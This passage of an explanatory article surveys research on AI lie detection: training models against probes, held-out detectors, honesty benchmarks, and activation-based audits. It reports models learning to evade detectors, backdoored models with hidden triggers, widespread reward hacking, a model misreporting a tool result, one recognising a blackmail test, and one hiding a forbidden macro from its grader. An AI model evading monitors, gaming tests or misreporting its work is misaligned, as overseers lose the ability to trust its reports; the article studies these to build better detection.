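The 10-point fall seems to be real learning. The trained model scored about the same as before on most standard benchmarks, and it made about as many factual claims per answer (63.4 against 63.6), so the fall didn't come from making fewer claims. Gemini, not the probes, counted the hallucinations, but the probes had been trained on Gemini's grades, so any mistakes Gemini makes consistently could affect both the probes and the count.

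Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose among 32 attempted corrections, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The share of successful corrections hardly changed. This suggests that the probes still ranked the attempts well, though their scores may have changed. The test covered one training run.

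The probes that flag hallucinations also worked on the trained model. In the version with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. This is weaker evidence about training on a detector, because the reward did not depend on those probes' scores.

The Goodfire experiment's success probably depended more on what it rewarded than on its use of a frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave also took their detector's readings from the original model, and their GRPO models still learned to evade it. Their simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth, so the best strategy was to lie. The Goodfire experiment didn't reward false claims as such, and a model that didn't know the answer could score well by retracting its claim. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still lead to evasion.

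### Training on one probe or ten

If one probe can be fooled, a developer might train on several. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They studied toxicity instead of deception because a text classifier can measure it.

In one experiment, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. In the other, they trained the model to predict toxic comments and passed gradients through the probe to limit the damage. Afterwards they tested held-out probes, which they had trained beforehand and kept out of the process, and new probes trained on the finished model.

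| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, gradients through one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, gradients through ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

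The untrained model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. Training on labels from probes reduced that rate without ruining detection. The probes performed worst after training that used only the text classifier, so leaving probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on the probe's choices favors preserving the features that the probe uses.

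Training the model with gradients through a probe reduced toxicity very little. The rates come from 100 prompts, so the fall from 38% to 35% is a difference of three replies, and another run of the ten-probe version gave 37%. Using ten probes instead of one did not reduce toxicity in either experiment, though it may have helped to preserve detection under DPO.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are mostly unnecessary because a developer can train a new probe afterwards. The table only partly supports this, since after DPO on one probe, the new probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once, so differences this small may be noise. Training a new probe also requires correct labels, which are easy to get for toxicity but which developers often lack for lies.

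### The dispute over training on interpretability

Many safety researchers object to this line of work. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output, because they use interpretability to find out that a model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to hide its thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

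The argument became more heated in February 2026, when critics attacked Goodfire's plan to guide training with interpretability, which the company calls "intentional design". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes some stand-in for what developers want, and that whether internal signals are worse stand-ins than outputs is an empirical question. Some criteria may be easier to specify using internal signals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew that someone was watching.

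Nanda defends only research into this kind of training, and with conditions. Training tends to take the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. Nanda worries more about methods that regularly retrain the probe while the model is being trained. These might make the model hard to read with any probe, whereas a model trained against one fixed probe may still be readable by another.

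Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, offers a narrower defence in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about ordinary language models, but makes an exception for a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. A detector could read the beliefs and influence a reward that updates only the desires, so training would not directly change the part the detector reads. Byrnes later added that such a system could still learn to repeat a deception that the detector had missed by chance. Language models don't store beliefs and desires separately, so this argument doesn't justify any of the experiments above.

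The experiments do bear on several of the other claims:

- *Training on a detector can teach evasion.* Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models confirm this, even though the detector only labelled the data.
- *It always does.* The same study counts against this, since a high-recall detector produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers. So does *Features as Rewards*, although hallucinations are often honest mistakes and a model has less reason to hide them.
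- *Good behaviour wins when it is easier to learn than evasion.* The contrast between the two studies fits Nanda's argument, but they differ in too many ways to prove it.
- *A fixed probe leaves later probes intact.* The toxicity results support this for a trait that is visible in the text. For deception, the evidence is less reassuring, as the next part explains.
- *Retraining the probe during training is worse.* None of these four studies tested it.

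One commenter on Nanda's post objected that the burden of proof is the wrong way round. If a method seems to stop bad behaviour, companies will probably use it unless someone shows that it hides the behaviour instead, and showing that requires a detector that the training has not compromised.

### Why a developer needs a held-out detector

Both camps consider it important to keep an independent measure for checking, and Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring whenever a detector helps to label training data. To see why independence matters, suppose a model tells 100 lies, and detectors A and B each catch 90 of them. A developer trains on A until the model no longer tells any lie that A catches. Ten lies remain, and A catches none of them. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B catches nine of the ten. If B misses the same lies as A, neither detector shows that the model still lies.

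A held-out detector is therefore useful only if it makes different mistakes from the one used in training, and keeping a second probe in reserve doesn't ensure that. After training the model, *Scaling Trends* fitted a new probe to its activations, using the same kind of data as for the original probe. The new probe gave the same rate of undetected lies as the original, within the margin of error, perhaps because both had learned from the same examples and missed the same lies.

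A low cosine similarity between two probes does not show that they make different mistakes. The ten toxicity probes had an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.25, but they could still make the same mistakes because all ten were trained on the same kind of comment.

A better test is to run both detectors on the same known lies and count how many B catches among those A misses. If B catches 90% of all the lies but only 20% of those A misses, it will find about two of the ten that remain after training. To make B's mistakes differ from A's, a developer can train B on other kinds of lies, have it read the activations at a follow-up question, or use something other than a probe, such as a model that reads the chain of thought or a fact-checker with web search. Checks against known facts are especially valuable because they don't depend on the model's activations.

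Nanda doubts that interpretability is good enough for this role yet, and does not trust any existing lie detector. If a held-out detector finds no lies, that is therefore only limited evidence that the model is honest. It is still better to keep the detector out of training, because even a weak detector can reveal some of the remaining lies if training has not compromised it.

A developer can also make a held-out detector a less reliable check without putting it in the training code. Retraining until a model passes selects on the detector's reading. Suppose each deceptive model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer changes the settings and trains again after every failure, the chance that at least one of ten deceptive models passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer who needs to compare many training runs should use one detector for the comparisons and save another for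 the model intended for release.

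## Which use favours safety over capability

A safety team with a good truth probe could use it to build a monitor that flags lies or to make the model's answers more truthful. Either would be an improvement, but the team's time is limited and companies will build some of these tools without its help. The team therefore needs to know which use would improve safety more than it improves capability or sales.

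In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define "differential safety progress" as technical work that improves the safety of AI systems more than their other properties. They call passing off other work as safety research "safetywashing". For example, a company could train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a truthfulness test, and advertise it as safer.

### A test for differential usefulness

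Two questions help to judge a tool:

- Would developers build it anyway, for commercial reasons?
- Do overseers learn something from it that product metrics, such as accuracy and customer ratings, don't show?

A tool is most useful for safety if overseers learn something new from it and developers wouldn't build it anyway. Commercial motives therefore determine how much difference a safety team makes. If a company would release a tool for correcting hallucinations six months from now, a team that builds it today makes it available six months sooner. The team makes a larger difference by building an audit tool that no company would ever build.

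New evidence matters to overseers deciding whether to release a model, because an honest model and one that lies skilfully may have the same product metrics.

Whether a tool helps oversight is a separate question from whether a safety team needs to build it. A monitor for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task, gives overseers new evidence, because cheating also raises benchmark scores and the usual metrics can therefore hide it. But a safety team may not need to build the monitor, since reward hacking is a problem for any company that sells coding agents and developers have commercial reasons to detect it.

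### Measuring overlap with capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is that weighting, then

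capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with a Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If they rank 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1, the squared differences add up to 36 and the correlation is −0.8.

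The results varied a lot between benchmarks. A higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% |
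| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Li and colleagues tested Inference-Time Intervention, the early steering method, mainly on TruthfulQA. They compared the same models with and without steering, so the gains did not come from more capable models. But steering improved a property that developers were already improving by building larger models. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow.

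They also doubt that researchers will keep controlling for capability in their comparisons. In earlier work on image classifiers, researchers proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later papers returned to measures that did not.

A developer can't tell what a particular technique does from a correlation across models, so they also have to test the same model before and after applying it. The target shift, for example, made Llama far more honest on MASK but much worse at MMLU. That improves honesty more than capability, but a technique also has to do some good, and few companies would deploy the resulting model.

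### Whether larger models are more honest

Eight months after *Safetywashing*, a partly different team under the same lead author published MASK. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

More recent results are mixed. In October 2026, honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, ranged from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended thinking, while Claude Opus 4, the larger model in that family, scored 87.9%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.7%, below the older Llama 3.1 405B at 61.4%. Neither size nor release date seems to explain these differences, so the developers' training choices probably matter more.

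The score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and cases in which the model has no stable belief count as honest. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that scores 96% therefore lied in 4% of cases, but may have stated the truth in far fewer than 96%.

A preview of an individual researcher's project, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, reports on seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with training compute, and most of the new models were about as honest as the old trend predicted, or less. Two were much more honest than predicted and were also among the most accurate, which suggests that a highly capable model can also be honest. However, the preview does not name these two models, and estimates of training compute for closed models are uncertain.

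Some companies have clearly improved their models' honesty, which weakens the claim that companies will neglect it. This improvement also makes independent evidence of honesty more valuable, because overseers need to know whether a model that rarely lies on a well-known type of test is as honest when it does not suspect a test.

### The argument for monitoring first

The argument for giving detection priority has three premises and a conclusion:

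1. Correcting false outputs makes a better product.
2. Detecting them gives overseers evidence about the model.
3. Such evidence is scarcer than product improvements, because companies already have strong reasons to improve their products.
4. Safety researchers should therefore work on detection first.

The claim about products largely holds for hallucinations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, for instance, cut hallucinations by more than half at a small fraction of the cost of grading with a larger model.

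Developers have less commercial reason to correct lies than other falsehoods, because some customers want the model to lie. In 27% of the private MASK examples, the system prompt gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The business that writes such a prompt is the paying customer, and a more honest model would serve it worse. A developer might then have a commercial reason not to correct the lie, even though the user would benefit, so work on correction can be neglected in these cases.

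The case for detection as evidence rests on the fear that a model will deceive its evaluators. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) describes a model that becomes misaligned, hides this during evaluation, and then does harm after release, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. A reliable lie detector would expose the deception during evaluation, so the developer could change the training and test again instead of having only one chance to get alignment right. *AI Safety at the Frontier* makes a similar point about audits, since interviewing a model is unreliable if the model can deceive the interviewer about its goals.

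Evidence of this kind may be hard to get from text. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model. FAR.AI's Deception Team trained several models to show how a monitor that reads only text could fail. One gave accurate safety judgments on nearly everything but always approved its own transcripts when they contained help with bioweapons. Another used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and convincingly denied having this goal unless the questioner gave a password.

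These models show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Probes also did badly on many of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie. Text alone can be enough to detect ordinary lies. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its MASK answers in a way that removed the pressure to lie, its admissions and denials matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. So detection does yield evidence, but current probes are least reliable on some of the lies that overseers most need to find.

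Detectors also have commercial value, so the claim that evidence is scarce is too broad. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports cheating in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. That count is generous, since the examples of cheating include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. Goodfire's probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the chain of thought. The company suggests using the probes to pause a run while the model is cheating and to find broken tasks that reward cheating. Developers would pay for both, because they don't want to use computing power to teach a model to cheat.

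Customers have less reason to pay for detecting lies that don't harm them. For example, a model could serve customers well while hiding its aims from an auditor, and this wouldn't lead to complaints or lost sales. Detectors for such lies are therefore more likely to be scarce, and they are also harder to build and test.

Even if all three premises held, it would not follow that a team should always improve its detector before anything else. Anthropic noted in August 2026 that a reliable lie detector would make hiding more costly for a model, but would help only if operators had a way to correct what it found. As a rough guide,

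share of lies that lead to a response = recall × chance that someone acts on a flag

If a detector catches 90% of lies but people act on only 10% of its flags, they respond to 9% of lies. If another detector catches only 50% but people act on 80% of its flags, they respond to 40%. A team with the first detector would gain much more by acting on more of its flags than by raising recall to 95%.

A monitor could also make a developer too confident, leading it to release a powerful model it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. That would speed up deployment and possibly increase the risk. FAR.AI's team considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with only a lie detector to prevent harm.

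The argument best supports the narrower conclusion that safety researchers should prioritise detecting lies that customers are unlikely to notice, provided someone will investigate the flagged statements.

### The case for correction

Falsehoods harm people now. If a chatbot gives someone a false account of how two medicines interact, a flag that an engineer reads next week will not protect that person. If a service gives a million answers and 2% contain a serious falsehood, a correction that halved this rate would prevent 10,000 such answers. A monitor would protect users from them only if the developer also blocked or corrected the answers it flagged. Better evidence about a model might prevent a much larger harm later, but that benefit is uncertain.

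A corrected model could also provide evidence about the original. In their November 2025 study, Wang and colleagues imagined a "truth serum" for AI, a technique that would produce a version of a model that honestly reports what it knows. A developer could release this version or, if the technique had side effects such as weaker capabilities or an unwillingness to write fiction, keep it in-house and use it to audit the original. More speculatively, its assessments could help set the rewards used to train the original.

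The in-house version does well on both questions in the test. Companies have little commercial reason to build it, because customers would not buy a model that writes worse answers. An auditor might also learn things from it that are hidden in the original. This supports correcting a copy more than correcting the product.

However, the serum still needs checking. Wang and colleagues knew what their test models were lying about, and even their best method worked only part of the time. If a treated copy of a real model reports no hidden aims, the original may have none, or the treatment may have failed. An auditor needs other evidence to tell which, and a detector could supply some of it. Using the copy's assessments as rewards, as proposed, could also train the original to tell lies that the copy doesn't recognise.

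### How the verdict differs for hallucinations and lies

Correction is the better choice for most hallucinations. A wrong population figure, for example, inconveniences the customer but reveals little about the model's aims, so a developer loses little safety evidence by fixing it. Companies already measure such errors, and a fact-checker with web search can often find them without reading the model's activations. Safety researchers can mostly leave this work to companies, though it may show them how models respond to training on internal signals.

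A strategic lie is one that serves some aim, such as avoiding correction or passing an audit. One such lie may matter more than many simple factual errors. Correcting the false answer leaves the aim in place, and the user may never have noticed anything wrong. The developer should therefore keep the original answer and its activations, look for similar cases, and try to find the cause in training. If the lie could hurt someone in the meantime, the developer should block or correct it while saving the evidence.

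An overseer has to tell the two apart before applying either rule. A fact-checker can establish that a claim is false. A truth probe can then help show whether the model represents it as false, though even that doesn't prove the model had a reason to lie. The overseer can test for a motive by changing what the model stands to gain. If an agent reports a failed test accurately when the failure doesn't matter, but hides it when the failure would end the project, lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

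Some falsehoods serve an aim that came from the company using the model, as when it tells the model to conceal a defect from a buyer. The lie is deliberate, but it is poor evidence that the model has an aim of its own. Correcting it therefore protects the buyer, and the auditor loses less evidence about the model's own aims.

### What developers do with internal readings

Anthropic used internal readings in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the tool, which translates activations into text. It starts from two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation,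 training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The evaluated versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training changes only the two copies, so it does not teach the model under audit to hide anything.

In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Steering the model towards English might have fixed the answers but left the faulty data in place. The finding also had commercial value, since customers would complain about unexpected replies in Russian.

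An accuracy score can miss a misreported result, as another case shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so its answer was right but it had misreported the tool's result. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had already revealed this habit. The internal readings helped to explain it by indicating that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that figure. References to deception appeared in the readings only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

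Readings of a model's activations were most clearly useful for oversight when they suggested that the model recognised a test. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An evaluator who read only the text would record a pass. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, that pass is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

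A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found that the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line saying it had used none. The descriptions suggested that the model meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work, although it never wrote down that intention.

These descriptions of a model's thoughts are unreliable and often contain false details about the text the model is reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur over several tokens. They also checked their explanations by other means, such as inspecting the training data or steering the model to see whether its behaviour changed. Steering was an experimental check, and the practical benefit came from reading the activations and investigating the findings.

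Outsiders know little about how common this practice is. FAR.AI's Deception Team asks companies to disclose more about how they align their models after initial training, how well their monitoring works at scale, and whether speed, accuracy or false alarms matter most to them in a lie detector. Without that information, researchers may build detectors companies can't use, or repeat work companies have already done.

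### Comparing five choices

Monitoring the model and steering a copy of it do best on differential usefulness, because they give overseers evidence and leave the customer's product much the same. Neither protects users directly. Steering only when the detector flags an answer is a reasonable compromise when a false answer could do harm and the detector rarely flags honest ones. Training is better suited to hallucinations than to strategic lies, and *Avoiding AI Deception* found that it produces honesty only under certain conditions, including high detector recall. The table compares these options as a developer might use them. Its ratings are judgments based on the experiments, not measurements on a common scale.

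| Choice | User benefit | Evidence kept | Cost | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | None until someone acts on a flag | High: the original answer and activations remain | Very low for a simple probe, plus time to review flags | Little, though a trusted monitor may speed up release |
| Always steer | Fewer falsehoods, but ordinary answers may get worse | Low, unless the developer saves scores from before the edit and reruns a sample unsteered | Low per answer, plus a search for good settings on each model | Mixed: more truthful answers, but sometimes weaker general ability |
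| Steer on flags | Corrects some falsehoods with less damage to other answers, but can make an honest answer false | Medium to high, if the developer logs each flag and the score before the edit | Low to moderate, plus work to set and check the threshold | Some, with less loss of general ability than constant steering |
| Steer a copy | None directly | High: the original answer remains, with a second one for comparison | About double the computing for each prompt checked, plus checks for false confessions | Very little, because customers don't receive the copy's answers |
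| Train on the detector | Potentially large and lasting, but training may teach the model to evade the detector | Low, unless the developer keeps the original model and a held-out detector | High: a training run and independent checks afterwards | Potentially the largest, especially from fewer hallucinations |
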